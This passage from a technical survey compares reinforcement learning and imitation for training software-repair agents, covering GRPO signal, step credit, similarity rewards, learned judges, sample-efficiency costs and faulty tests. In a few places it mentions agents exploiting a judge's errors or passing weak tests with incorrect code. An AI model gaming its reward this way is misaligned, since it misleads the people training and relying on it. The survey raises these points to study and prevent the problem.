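The expression is highest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero at p = 0 and p = 1. For small p it is roughly G × p, so halving the success rate nearly halves the number of mixed groups. *DRIFT* (2026) reserves full-strength GRPO updates for tasks with p between 0.2 and 0.8, where at least 83.2% of groups are mixed. Easy tasks therefore supply almost none of the useful data in GRPO, although they supply most of the data in rejection sampling.

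Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare outcomes more weight. In a group of eight attempts, a single pass has an advantage of +2.65, a single failure has −2.65, and each of four passes has +1. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) describes how, as a model improves, most groups become almost entirely correct, the advantages of correct attempts shrink toward zero, and learning slows down.

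The right difficulty thus changes during training. With executable tasks, a trainer can remeasure p for the current model and replace tasks that have become too easy, whereas saved trajectories show only how often some earlier model succeeded.

Coding projects lose many groups this way. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had to discard or resample 34.3% of groups when they trained a 9-billion-parameter model with test rewards, because all attempts in the group had the same result. *CodeMidas* (2026) keeps only tasks with both successful and failed attempts. In *Train Less, Learn More* (2026), the share of problems on which every attempt failed correlated strongly with worse performance (r = −0.86). This does not show that the wasted groups caused the difference, because a weaker model would fail more problems anyway.

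A trainer can get some signal from groups in which every attempt fails. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) attributes the loss of this signal to GRPO's subtraction of the group's mean reward. If every failure counts as negative regardless of the group's other results, the model can still learn to avoid its failed answers. This worked on school mathematics, but on long coding attempts it would probably also discourage sensible steps, since there are no passing attempts to offset them.

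*Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) instead starts the model partway through a reference solution. The model succeeds more often when it receives more of the solution, so the trainer can adjust the difficulty of a reasoning problem almost continuously. To start a coding agent midway, the trainer must also restore the files, packages and build results that the earlier steps produced.

### Credit over long attempts

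GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If an agent finds the right file and reproduces the bug but then chooses the wrong fix, all its steps receive an advantage of −0.58. Comparing many attempts eventually separates good steps from bad ones, but this takes longer when each attempt has a hundred steps and few attempts pass.

*SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by branching from saved states. Each attempt runs in a small virtual machine. After every turn, the system saves the conversation so far and the changes to the machine's disk. Background processes are forbidden, so the disk and the conversation contain everything needed to resume.

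A group again has eight attempts, but only two start from the beginning. The other six are branches, three from each. If at least one of the original two passes, the branches continue from a chosen turn without help. If both fail, the model reviews them, with access to details such as which tests failed, then picks promising turns to return to and writes a new next step for each. In this case, every successful branch has an advantage of 1 and every failed branch has 0, so the successful ones still provide a signal.

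The model trains on text that omits its review but includes the new step, written as though the agent had thought of it unaided. Liu and colleagues first tried adding the advice as a message from a user, but the agent quoted the message and relied on facts it would not normally have. The branches still depend on that advice, so they aren't strictly on-policy. In effect, the method combines reinforcement learning with imitation of the model's own better-informed attempts, much like Wang and colleagues' method of using hints.

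Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B on 2,115 real pull-request tasks, chosen for their long reference patches, and compared SPROUT with standard GRPO on the same tasks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Before training | Standard GRPO | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard | 51 | 62.7% | 74.5% | 84.3% |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 37.2% | 33.6% | 40.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 49.4% | 39.3% | 64.0% |

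SPROUT beat standard GRPO by 13.9 points on average and cut the time per training step from 3.77 to 2.28 hours. Part of that lead exists because standard GRPO made the model worse on two of the three benchmarks. Compared with the untrained model, SPROUT gained 21.6, 3.5 and 14.6 points. The gain on DeepSWE amounts to four tasks, and the comparison doesn't include margins of error.

The result also depends on more than branching. In a separate experiment without training, Liu and colleagues used the method to search for solutions to DeepSWE tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna. A single attempt per task solved 42.5% of the tasks, and the full method solved 85.8%. The method solved 49.6% without the newly written steps, and 53.1% when they told the reviewing model only that the attempt had failed. Most of the benefit came from advice based on detailed test results, which standard GRPO never uses.

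Detailed test results can also give credit to individual steps. Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MILE*, copy each change the agent makes into a second sandbox and run the tests there while the agent carries on. They turn the results into a measure of progress:

progress = (share of fail-to-pass tests now passing) − 0.1 if any pass-to-pass test has broken − 0.5 × (share of pass-to-pass tests broken)

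A step's credit depends on how much it changes this number. In the paging bug, adding one to the page count fixes the only fail-to-pass test but breaks the only pass-to-pass test, so progress rises from 0 to 0.4. Switching to `math.ceil` raises it to 1. An agent can't accumulate credit by repeatedly breaking and repairing the same thing, because the loss cancels the gain. Cui and colleagues also give a smaller credit for opening the files that need changing, and pass some of each later gain back to the steps before it.

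On SWE-bench Verified, the model's score rose from 53.6% to 63.8%, compared with 58.2% for standard GRPO, and it needed fewer turns (82 per attempt compared with 114). Without any credit for steps, it scored 59.4%. Removing only the credit based on tests lowered the score by 3.1 points, and removing only the credit for opening files lowered it by 1.8. The file credit could be computed from a static instruction-solution pair, because the reference patch identifies the files, but the test credit, which contributed more, requires running the tests. The extra test runs added only about two seconds per attempt because they overlapped with the agent's own work.

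### Rewarding similarity to the reference patch

*SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) was the best-known early attempt at reinforcement learning without tests. It collected about 11 million pull requests from GitHub and selected those that fixed a reported bug. The model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, received the issue and the full text of the relevant files, then reasoned about the problem and wrote its edits in one pass. An answer in the wrong format scored −1. Any other answer scored between 0 and 1 according to its textual similarity to the reference patch, and GRPO updated the model using these scores. Over 1,600 training steps, the model wrote about 819,000 answers, which could all be scored without running any code.

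Wei and colleagues compared this with supervised fine-tuning from the same base model and the same pull requests. Each model received the files that needed editing and wrote one patch for each task in SWE-bench Verified.

| Training | Correctly formatted answers | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2% | 5.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.2% | 29.6% |
| GRPO, reward for exact match | 94.2% | 29.0% |
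| GRPO, reward for similarity | 95.6% | 34.8% |

Much of the improvement over the untrained model comes from learning the format, but this cannot explain the 5.2-point lead over supervised fine-tuning. That lead is good evidence that static data can support useful reinforcement learning, but weaker evidence about the learning method, because the supervised model also trained on general conversations and other coding data.

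The score for exact matching is low because almost no answer matches the developer's patch exactly, so nearly every group consists of equal scores, which teach the model nothing. Similarity scores nearly always differ within a group, so the model can learn from them even when every patch is wrong.

Similarity rewards can also favor a wrong answer over a correct one. For the paging bug, the faulty line that adds one was slightly more similar to the developer's line than the correct one with `math.ceil`. In a group of these two answers, dividing by the standard deviation turns this small difference into an advantage of +1 for the faulty line and −1 for the correct one. Zeng and colleagues show a real case in which a correct fix for the plotting library matplotlib had a similarity of only 0.468 because it arranged the code differently. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may discourage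 equivalent solutions. The results suggest that similarity still favored better solutions often enough to be useful, at least for a model that started at 5.4%.

The trained model's best-known score, 41.0%, is much higher than 34.8% because the scaffold chose among 500 patches per issue by executing up to 30 generated tests. SWE-RL trained the model only to write patches, not to work in a codebase over many turns, and Wei and colleagues list this lack of interaction as a limitation.

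### Learned judges

A model trained to judge patches can recognize a correct solution that looks different from the developer's. It can also give two failed attempts different scores, which tests normally don't do. But according to *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), judges that don't run code can be less reliable and may respond more to style than to function.

In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a judge with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time. It scores an agent's whole trajectory and final patch in the same yes-or-no way as Pan and colleagues' verifier, but it was trained on about 100,000 trajectories, roughly 40 times as many. Several agents produced these trajectories in four collections of executable tasks, and fail-to-pass tests supplied all the labels.

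A common measure of such a judge is its AUC, the chance that the judge scores a random correct attempt higher than a random wrong one. Guessing gives 50%. SWE-RM reached 77% to 78% on attempts by two Qwen3-Coder models.

For reinforcement learning, a judge's scores must also be well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of attempts scored 0.9 are correct. Every score affects the model in reinforcement learning, whereas picking the best of several attempts depends only on which one scores highest. Shum and colleagues compared two judges that were almost equally good at picking the best attempt. One had an AUC 9.5 points lower and about three times the calibration error, and training with it collapsed.

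Their best results came from combining the judge with the tests. The reward was 1 plus the judge's score for a solved issue, the score alone for an unsolved one, and the score minus 0.5 for an unfinished attempt. A passing attempt always ranks at least as high as a failing one, and the judge's score separates attempts with the same result. The agent trained with this reward reached 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% when trained with tests alone. A three-point difference on 500 tasks could be due to chance, but the combination was also ahead by 1.5 to 2.5 points on four other benchmarks.

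The agent trained with the judge alone improved faster at first but then fell behind the agent trained with the combined reward. On the four other benchmarks, the judge-only agent scored within 1.3 points of the agent trained with tests alone. A badly calibrated judge did much more harm. The agent trained with it scored 21.0% on SWE-bench Multilingual, compared with 33.3% for the agent trained with tests alone.

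Zeng and colleagues wanted to remove containers from training altogether. Their judge, Dockerless, has 9 billion parameters and receives the issue, the reference patch and the agent's patch. It works as follows:

1. The judge writes two to four questions, such as where the fix should take effect or what else it might break.
2. For each question, a separate copy of the model searches the codebase with read-only commands and reports what it finds.
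3. The judge reads the answers and both patches, and predicts 1 for a correct patch or 0 for an incorrect one. The relative probability of 1 is the reward.

A stronger model produced examples of this procedure for 3,700 issues from SWE-Gym and a similar multilingual collection. Zeng and colleagues kept only the examples whose verdicts matched the test results. The finished judge reached an AUC of 81.0% on Verified and 72.1% on a multilingual benchmark. The best earlier open judge, from the 2025 DeepSWE project (not the benchmark of the same name), reached 66.7% and 62.9%.

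Searching the codebase contributed less to Dockerless's accuracy than its design suggests. Without any questions, Dockerless reached 78.3% accuracy on Verified. GPT-5.4, without special training, reached 75.9% when given the same issue and patches. Much of the accuracy therefore probably comes from access to the reference patch and from training on test results.

Zeng and colleagues then trained the same agent with three different rewards. The agent worked in full containers when the reward came from tests, but in a plain Linux system without the projects' dependencies when it came from Dockerless.

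| Reward | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 60.6% | 47.7% | 35.3% |
| DeepSWE's judge | 60.6% | 47.3% | 34.1% |
| Dockerless | 62.0% | 50.0% | 35.2% |
| Tests | 62.4% | 51.3% | 35.7% |

Dockerless came within 1.3 points of test-based rewards on all three benchmarks. But the test-based rewards added only 1.8, 3.6 and 0.4 points after just 50 training steps. When the best available reward adds so little, a good substitute and a mediocre one will score about the same. A longer run might separate them, because the agent would have more time to find and exploit the judge's errors.

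The judge also saves no time during training. Its reward took the longest of the three to compute, though still only 7.2% of the total time per attempt. It does save the work of installing each project, but some of what an installed project offers is hard to replace. When Zeng and colleagues compared agents trained by imitation alone, the one trained on trajectories from containers scored 7.0 points higher on Rust tasks and 13.3 points higher on C tasks, which they attribute to compiler messages.

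### Test results behind the judges

SWE-RM, Dockerless and the verdict model that Sun and colleagues built for SWE-World all learned what a correct patch is from the results of tests that someone had run. They apply what they learned from some thousands of runnable tasks to tasks that nobody has made runnable. Training them therefore still requires runnable tasks, and they can reproduce the tests' mistakes. Dockerless and SWE-World also need a reference patch for every new task. Of these methods, only SWE-RL trained without any test results, and its reward is the crudest.

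Judges may also become outdated. SWE-RM raised the score of one of the Qwen3-Coder models from 51.6% to 62.0% by choosing among 32 attempts. When Yao and colleagues used it to choose among eight attempts by two newer models, it beat random choice by only about three points. The smaller number of attempts explains some of the difference, but the newer models' attempts also differed from those SWE-RM was trained on. The same problem could arise in reinforcement learning, because the agent being judged changes throughout training.

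Yao and colleagues use a judge to get more from existing tests. Before training, GPT-5.6 Sol compares earlier passing and failing attempts at each task and writes a list of weighted criteria, such as whether the agent reproduced the bug. During training, each attempt stops after 40 turns, and a judge scores the unfinished work against the list. On held-out tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the resulting agent scored 51.6%, compared with 49.7% for one trained on complete attempts with test rewards. Training also used 52.7% fewer tokens, partly because the judge's scores showed usable differences in about 90% of groups of attempts.

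The two rewards agreed on only 60.9% of pairs of attempts, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Surprisingly, a reward so loosely related to the tests worked as well as they did. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, but some may be useful, because an agent can do good work for 40 turns and then fail for reasons unrelated to its early steps.

An agent can also judge its own work. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have the model in training compare pairs of its attempts that had the same test result, and they add a small bonus for the better debugging. The bonus never ranks a failed attempt above one that passed. The method improved two Qwen3 models on both benchmarks tried.

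### What practice adds, and when it stalls

Imitation can only teach a student model what appears in the trajectories it receives. If the student makes a mistake that its teacher never makes, those trajectories contain no example of how to avoid it. In on-policy training, the model's own attempts contain its mistakes, and training on the attempts' scores makes those mistakes less likely. The model can also find solutions that no teacher demonstrated. Golubev and colleagues trained an agent without a teacher, and it gained about twice as much from reinforcement learning as from imitating its own successes.

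Reinforcement learning may also do less harm than supervised fine-tuning to a model's other skills. Wei and colleagues tested their models on problems unrelated to repairing software, including HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the HumanEval+ score from 76.2% to 73.2%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 79.9%. The mathematics scores were 63.2% before training, 54.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 73.7% after reinforcement learning, but these differences mostly reflect how well each model followed the required answer format. With more lenient grading, the three scores were 70.9%, 71.7% and 73.7%.

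It is less clear how often practice teaches a model to solve new problems rather than making it more reliable on problems it could already solve. *MAG* (2026), a study of agents that operate websites, gave each model six tries per task. The share of tasks solved at least once rose from 14.4% after supervised fine-tuning to 21.3% after GRPO, which suggests that the model learned to solve some new tasks. But the gain came partly from experts, because the trainers had added expert attempts to some of the groups of attempts that GRPO compares, and almost no other groups had mixed results.

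Reinforcement learning often adds little after an agent has been thoroughly trained to imitate a strong teacher. Imitation raised the score of Sun and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter agent from 6.2% to 52.0%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 55.0%. Their 4-billion-parameter agent gained slightly more from reinforcement learning, rising from 25.6% to 30.0%.

Reinforcement learning sometimes adds nothing to supervised fine-tuning. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) describes a web agent that succeeded in 49.1% of its attempts after supervised fine-tuning. No GRPO setting improved on this. Small updates left the agent's behavior unchanged, larger ones lowered its score by 15 points, and the largest reduced it to zero because the agent stopped producing valid commands. Larger groups didn't help. GRPO, like repeated sampling,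 depends on the success rate on each task rather than the average. The average of 49.1% looked ideal only because it combined tasks that the agent nearly always solved with others that were much harder.

Training on a small set of tasks also stops helping after a while. Yao and colleagues trained an agent with test rewards on only 250 tasks, and its validation score stopped improving within 128 to 256 steps.

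A faulty reward causes the most damaging failures, because the agent appears to improve while it gets worse. In Sun and colleagues' failed run with a weaker verdict model, the agent's attempts became drastically shorter, which was the warning sign.

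## Sample efficiency by task, trajectory, token and dollar

A resolve rate measures how well a trained agent performs, but not how much data it took to train it. Supporters of executable environments argue that they are more sample-efficient than static data, meaning that a model improves more from the same amount of data. Whether this is true depends on how that amount is measured.

### Four ways to count

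Sample efficiency can refer to any of these quantities:

- Per task, it is the number of different issues a trainer needs to reach a given score.
- Per trajectory, it is the number of recorded attempts the student trains on.
- Per token, it is the amount of text. This can mean only the text the student trains on, or everything the trainer sampled, including discarded attempts.
- Per dollar, it is the total cost of preparing tasks, generating attempts and training the student.

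Suppose one trainer has 100 runnable tasks and a teacher model that passes 20% of the time. Ten attempts at each task produce 200 passing trajectories. Each passing trajectory takes five attempts on average, or 95,000 sampled tokens at 19,000 tokens per attempt. A second trainer has 200 tasks without tests, samples one attempt at each and keeps all 200 trajectories. The table uses Shen and colleagues' estimate that running their own teacher model costs about 13 cents per trajectory.

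| Quantity | 100 runnable tasks, ten attempts each | 200 tasks without tests, one attempt each |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories kept | 200 | 200 |
| Tokens trained on | 3.8 million | 3.8 million |
| Tokens sampled | 19 million | 3.8 million |
| Cost of running the teacher | $131 | $26 |

If the two students reached the same score, the runnable tasks would be twice as efficient per task and equally efficient per trajectory. But they would be one-fifth as efficient per sampled token, and even less efficient per dollar because installing 100 codebases adds to the cost. The tests would have to improve the student enough to justify the extra tokens and money.

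The estimate of 95,000 tokens per kept trajectory is probably too low, because it uses the 19,000-token figure from SWE-Gym's successful trajectories, and failed ones tend to be longer. If failures were 14% to 112% longer, the range found in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, a kept trajectory would take 106,000 to 180,000 tokens. SWE-Gym's teachers passed only about 8% of the time, so each success would take roughly 234,000 tokens even if failures were no longer than successes.

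The tokens in a trajectory are also only a small part of what a commercial provider charges for, because an agent sends the whole conversation back to the model before each new action. Shen and colleagues estimated from 100 SWE-smith trajectories that a typical one takes 35 calls to the model, which writes about 7,700 tokens and rereads about 749,000. Providers charge much less for rereading, but with Claude 3.7 Sonnet it still made up 54% of the cost of running the model.

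### How large a difference must be

Efficiency comparisons often depend on differences of a few points, which can arise by chance. Shen and colleagues trained models under 78 conditions, with three random seeds each, and found a median standard deviation of 1.2 points between seeds. In one experiment, one way of cutting long trajectories came out ahead with two seeds but 2.2 points behind another with the third.

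One proposed rule divides the difference between two methods' scores by the typical standard deviation. Under this rule, a result below 1 is unreliable, one between 1 and 2 is borderline, and one above 2 indicates a likely effect. The rule is too lenient when each method has only one run, because both scores are uncertain. With a typical standard deviation of 1.2 points, the difference has a standard deviation of 1.2 × √2, or 1.7 points, so it should be about 3.4 points to stand out clearly from chance. With three runs per method, about 2 points is enough.

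By this standard, the 0.8-point difference between SWE-World's simulated and real training data is too small to count, as is the 1.8-point difference between SWE-Zero and SWE-Hero alone. The 4.7 points gained by adding SWE-Hero as a second stage are enough to count, as are the 5.2 points by which SWE-RL beat supervised fine-tuning on the same pull requests. The three points that Shum and colleagues gained by adding a judge to the tests are borderline. These verdicts are rough because Shen's team measured only supervised fine-tuning, mostly of one model, and reinforcement learning results may vary more.

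Their rule also casts some doubt on their claim that stricter verification makes no difference. The largest gap in results between their thresholds was 2.4 standard deviations, which counts as a likely effect under the rule, although the largest of several gaps is expected to be bigger than a typical one.

### Why environments might need less data

One argument for environments is that a trainer can reuse them to produce new trajectories. Pan and colleagues' agent was still improving at 491 trajectories, and they concluded that their sampling budget limited it more than the number of tasks did. But repeated successes on the same task seem to add little, since capping them at two per task did not lower the score of their 7-billion-parameter model.

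Reuse doesn't require tests, either. Shen and colleagues generated 46,000 to 54,000 trajectories from each of three repositories by starting from different functions and from five points in each project's history. They trained a separate model on 8,000 trajectories from each repository. The model for Django, a web framework, resolved 52.2% of the Django tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.2% for its teacher model. A model trained on general data did not reach the teacher's level even with 16,000 trajectories. Django is public, so its code may have been in the Django model's earlier training data, and the advantage could be different on a private codebase.

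Environments can also provide data matched to the model's ability, through the choice of tasks and the model's own attempts. However, the model's own attempts are not always better data. Pan and colleagues got a worse agent when they trained it on its own successful attempts as well as its teachers'.

The third argument is that trajectories, unlike stored patches, show the agent making and correcting mistakes. This is plausible, but the execution-free trajectories of Ludwig and colleagues worked well without program output to reveal mistakes. These trajectories were also shorter, so the same number of training tokens covered more attempts.

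### Problems that become harder

The clearest evidence for matching training data to the model's ability comes from reasoning problems, not coding agents. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 programs that generate problems and check the answers. In one, the model must sort a list of numbers without running code, and longer lists make the problem harder. Training starts at the easiest level, and a harder level is added whenever the model solves at least 90% of the problems at the current hardest level.

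They compared this with fixed ranges of difficulty. When training included only the two easiest levels, the model eventually solved everything and stopped learning. When it included levels up to 100, most problems were unsuitable for the model, and learning was slow. They also trained four models on 256 of the programs with a fixed range of 0 to 20, which covered every level the adaptive version had reached. All four models did worse than with adaptive difficulty. Since the problems came from the same programs, the difference is good evidence for adjusting difficulty.

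Their best-known comparison is less well controlled. It started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU-hours on about 136,000 fixed problems. Adaptive training raised the model's average score on six benchmarks by 3.37 points in about 1,100 GPU-hours, while continued training on the old problems raised it by 0.49 points in 3,600. Adaptive training therefore produced about 22 times as much improvement per GPU-hour, but its problems were also new to the model, so part of the gain may come from their novelty.

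In another test, Zeng and colleagues started from a model without earlier reinforcement learning on reasoning and compared training on their programs with training on DeepMath-103K, a fixed collection of mathematics problems. After the same number of training steps, the model trained on the adaptive programs scored about two points higher. DeepMath-103K cost about $138,000 to build. The team says its own approach is far cheaper, but it does not give a cost for the considerable work of writing 400 programs by hand.

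Both sides of these comparisons had a way to check new answers. The fixed collections are static only in that their problems don't change, so the results don't show what a verifier adds to instruction-solution pairs. Difficulty is also much harder to adjust in coding tasks. A trainer can lengthen a list of numbers by one, but can't make a GitHub issue slightly harder in the same way, and usually has to choose from existing tasks.

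The number of different environments also matters. Zeng and colleagues trained models on 1, 4, 16 and 256 programs, and scores on unfamiliar kinds of problems rose with each increase, even though a single program could generate unlimited problems. In *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks*, Xiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) chained programs so that the output of one became the input of the next. Chains built from 50 programs worked about as well as 300 programs used separately. If coding is similar, 100 attempts at one issue will teach less than one attempt at each of 100 issues, but neither experiment tested this.

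### One bit per attempt

A different argument suggests that reinforcement learning should be extremely inefficient. If an attempt passes with probability p, its verdict carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A verdict therefore carries 1 bit at a pass rate of 50%, 0.72 bits at 20% and 0.29 bits at 5%, where most attempts fail as expected. A demonstration, by contrast, provides information with every token.

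Toby Ord made this argument in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Picking one token out of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits, but a trained model can already predict much of a text, so Ord estimates that each token adds only about 3 bits. At that rate, the 7,700 tokens an agent writes in a typical trajectory would carry about 23,000 bits, some 32,000 times as much as a pass/fail verdict at a 20% pass rate. The ratio for agents is probably smaller, because many of their commands are easy to predict. For tasks that take a million tokens, Ord estimates that a verdict provides less than a millionth of a bit per token.

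*LoRA Without Regret* (2025) uses the same distinction to explain an experimental result. LoRA trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. According to a summary of the paper, even the smallest version of LoRA matched full training when models learned mathematics by reinforcement learning. This fits the idea that the model has little information to store, though even a small amount can be valuable.

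A reply, *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), argues that the amount of information per token is not all that matters. Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model in a few hundred steps, and sometimes noticeably in ten. The reply attributes this to the kind of information involved, since a verdict concerns only whether the attempt succeeded, while most of what a model learns from predicting text has little to do with the task. If only information per token mattered, imitating one's own successful attempts should beat reinforcement learning, but according to the reply it does worse.

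Golubev and colleagues' results fit this account, since their agent gained more from reinforcement learning than from imitating its own successes. But the reply is explicitly speculative and reports no experiments. Counting steps also understates how much sampling reinforcement learning requires. With 128 tasks per step and eight attempts at each, ten steps take 10,240 attempts, or about 195 million sampled tokens at 19,000 per attempt.

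The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Ord accepts that the calculation only sets an upper limit on learning, that information varies in value, and that partial credit could raise the limit. According to the reply, reinforcement learning does provide few bits, and therefore works only when the model can already almost do the task. Both positions are consistent with a common practice of training coding agents first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning.

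There are few measurements of how well reinforcement learning scales. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale* uses benchmark data from OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that increasing reinforcement learning compute 10,000-fold improves performance about as much as increasing inference compute 100-fold. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) calls the data behind this estimate thin.

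The argument also applies less to executable environments in general than to reinforcement learning with a single verdict. In rejection sampling from a teacher, the verdict only selects the trajectories, and the student learns from every token the teacher wrote. An environment can return much more than one bit, and SWE-MILE and SPROUT both improved on standard GRPO by using detailed test results.

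### How scores rise with more data

Ludwig and colleagues trained their 14-billion-parameter model on execution-free trajectories from increasing numbers of pull requests. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 4.0% before training to 42.1% with 4,000 pull requests and 49.1% with 150,000. Beyond 4,000, each doubling of the data added 1.3 points on average, and most of the gain came before 32,000. The finished model scored higher, at 54.5%, possibly because it trained on two trajectories per pull request.

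Shen and colleagues published a fuller curve for SERA. The costs in the table include generating the trajectories on rented GPUs and training the 32-billion-parameter student model.

| Trajectories | SWE-bench Verified | Standard deviation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 33.5% | 0.8 | $75 |
| 750 | 36.4% | 1.3 | $140 |
| 1,500 | 38.9% | 1.2 | $280 |
| 3,000 | 39.7% | 1.6 | $560 |
| 4,200 | 41.8% | 3.6 | $784 |
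| 7,400 | 44.0% | 1.2 | $1,382 |
| 16,000 | 46.6% | 0.7 | $2,987 |

Each doubling of trajectories added about 2.5 points on average. The overall rise is far larger than the noise, but some individual steps are not, such as the 0.8-point gain from 1,500 to 3,000 trajectories.

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025) built 10,169 runnable tasks from 2,531 repositories for *Skywork-SWE* and collected 8,209 trajectories that passed real tests. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, trained on these trajectories, reached 38.0% on SWE-bench Verified and was still improving when the data ran out. The same model had reached 20.6% with SWE-Gym's 491 trajectories and a version of the same scaffold. If the number of trajectories explained the whole difference, each doubling would have added about 4.3 points, but the two projects also used different teacher models and tasks.

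These differences can matter more than the amount of data. Ludwig and colleagues trained the same model on the 13,200 SWE-Hero trajectories alone and reached 55.7%. That is 17.7 points above Skywork-SWE, with only 1.6 times as many trajectories. A stronger teacher probably explains much of this gap, though their student also used a longer context.

Trajectories from the same teacher differ in how much they improve a model. Shen and colleagues trained models on three sets of 3,000 trajectories, shortening those that were too long for the model's context. Training on trajectories that fit gave a score of 40.6%, and training on slightly longer ones that lost only their last steps gave 43.0%. A random sample of overlong trajectories, many of which lost much more, gave 37.5%. The 5.5-point difference between the two shortened sets is larger than the gain from 3,000 to 7,400 trajectories in the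 table. In *SWE-Dev*, a much smaller filtered set gave nearly the same results as the full one.

### Where SERA's cost figures come from

Shen and colleagues say that SERA is 26 times cheaper than reinforcement learning and 57 times cheaper than earlier synthetic data at equal performance. Both figures depend on a curve fitted to the points in the table:

score = c − a × cost^(−b)

Here c, about 70%, is the score the curve approaches as spending grows, and a and b determine how quickly it approaches that score. Solving for cost gives the spending at which SERA should match another project's score.

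The reinforcement learning comparison uses SkyRL-Agent, which trained the same base model to 39.4% in 4,601 GPU-hours, or $9,202 at $2 per hour. SERA's curve reaches 39.4% at $352, which gives the factor of 26. This factor is very sensitive to noise because the curve is fairly flat there. If SkyRL-Agent's score were 1.2 points higher or lower, a curve of this form would give a factor of about 18 or 36, respectively.

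SkyRL-Agent also learned without a teacher, while SERA's student imitated a model that scores about 50%. The factor therefore shows that copying a stronger model is cheap when one is available. It excludes the cost of training that model and is weak evidence about the cost of running tests.

The factor of 57 is SWE-smith's cost relative to SERA's at the same score. SWE-smith reached 32.6% for $3,395, while SERA's fitted curve gives $60 for that score, less than the $75 cost of its smallest actual run. SWE-smith cost more partly because each trajectory cost 52 cents, 2.8 times SERA's 19 cents, mainly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an expensive teacher. It also used about 6,500 trajectories, 20 times the roughly 320 that the curve implies SERA needs.

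That second factor depends heavily on the student. SWE-smith trained Qwen 2.5, while SERA trained the newer Qwen 3, which scored 24.4% before any training. In a fairer comparison, which used the same student, teacher and number of trajectories for both datasets, SERA led by 4.7 points. The cost breakdown has no separate entry for installing codebases or running tests, so readers can't work out from the factor of 57 how much SERA saves by avoiding them.

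The factors also depend on prices, rising to 53 and 115 if a commercial service runs SERA's teacher. Predictions beyond the measured range are even less certain. The paper estimates the cost of reaching 50.0% with the team's own hardware at $15,000 in one appendix and $47,000 in another.

### The missing comparison

The most direct test would train the same model on the same issues, once as static pairs and once as executable environments, but no published experiment appears to have done this. SWE-RL comes close by using the same pull requests for reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, but neither used an executable environment. Ludwig and colleagues compared trajectories with and without execution, but on different numbers of issues.

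SWE-Gym's tasks would be suitable for comparing the two kinds of training data. One student model could learn to write the reference patches, and a second could learn from a teacher model's passing trajectories. A third would have to learn from reasoning that the same teacher wrote to explain each reference patch without running anything. Without the third student, any advantage the second had over the first might come only from having a teacher. The experimenters would also need to plot each student's score against tasks, training tokens, sampled tokens and total cost, since the students' ranking could change with the unit.

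## How a task or its tests can be wrong

Most of these comparisons count an attempt as correct if it passes the tests. But some tests reject correct solutions and others accept incorrect ones. Both kinds of error get into the training data, and under reinforcement learning they can change what an agent learns to do.

### What makes a task valid

A task is valid if it meets three conditions. First, the description and codebase together determine what the program must do. Second, the environment runs and produces the same pass or fail result every time on the same code. Third, the tests accept every correct solution and reject every incorrect one. An incorrect solution that passes is a false accept, and a correct one that fails is a false reject.

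No finite set of tests strictly meets the last condition, since someone can always write a program that handles only the tested cases. In practice, the tests need to correctly classify the solutions that agents actually submit.

The paging bug's task would fall short of this if the issue said only that the report handles the last few orders badly. One agent might add a third page, and another might squeeze the seventh order onto the second page. Both fixes are reasonable given the issue, but the tests accept only the added page.

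Even when the issue is clear, the tests may require details that it doesn't mention. For example, the developer may also have made `page_count` raise an error for a page size of zero, with a test that checks the exact wording of the message. An agent that correctly fixes the missing page would then fail.

The two tests in the example are also too weak. The line `return round(n_orders / page_size + 0.5)` gives three pages for seven orders and two for six, so it passes both. For nine orders it gives four pages, the last of them blank. (Python rounds a number halfway between two integers to the even one, so 2.5 becomes 2 but 3.5 becomes 4.)

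A flaky test gives different results on identical code. If the program kept its order codes in a Python set, whose iteration order can vary between runs, a test that compares the printed report with a stored copy would pass on some runs and fail on others.

Finally, the repository may contain the answer, for instance in a later version of `paging.py` kept in the project's history. A copied fix is correct and should pass the tests, but it does not show that the agent can find or repair the bug.

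### Tests that reject right solutions

In 2026, OpenAI again audited part of SWE-bench Verified, which engineers had already screened for unfair tests. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. The tests required particular implementation details in 35.5% of the tasks and checked for functionality missing from the description in 18.8%.

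One task asks for a change to pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the issue, so many valid solutions fail. Another task comes from a pull request that fixed three faults in a function of the mathematics library SymPy. The description covers one of them, but the tests check all three.

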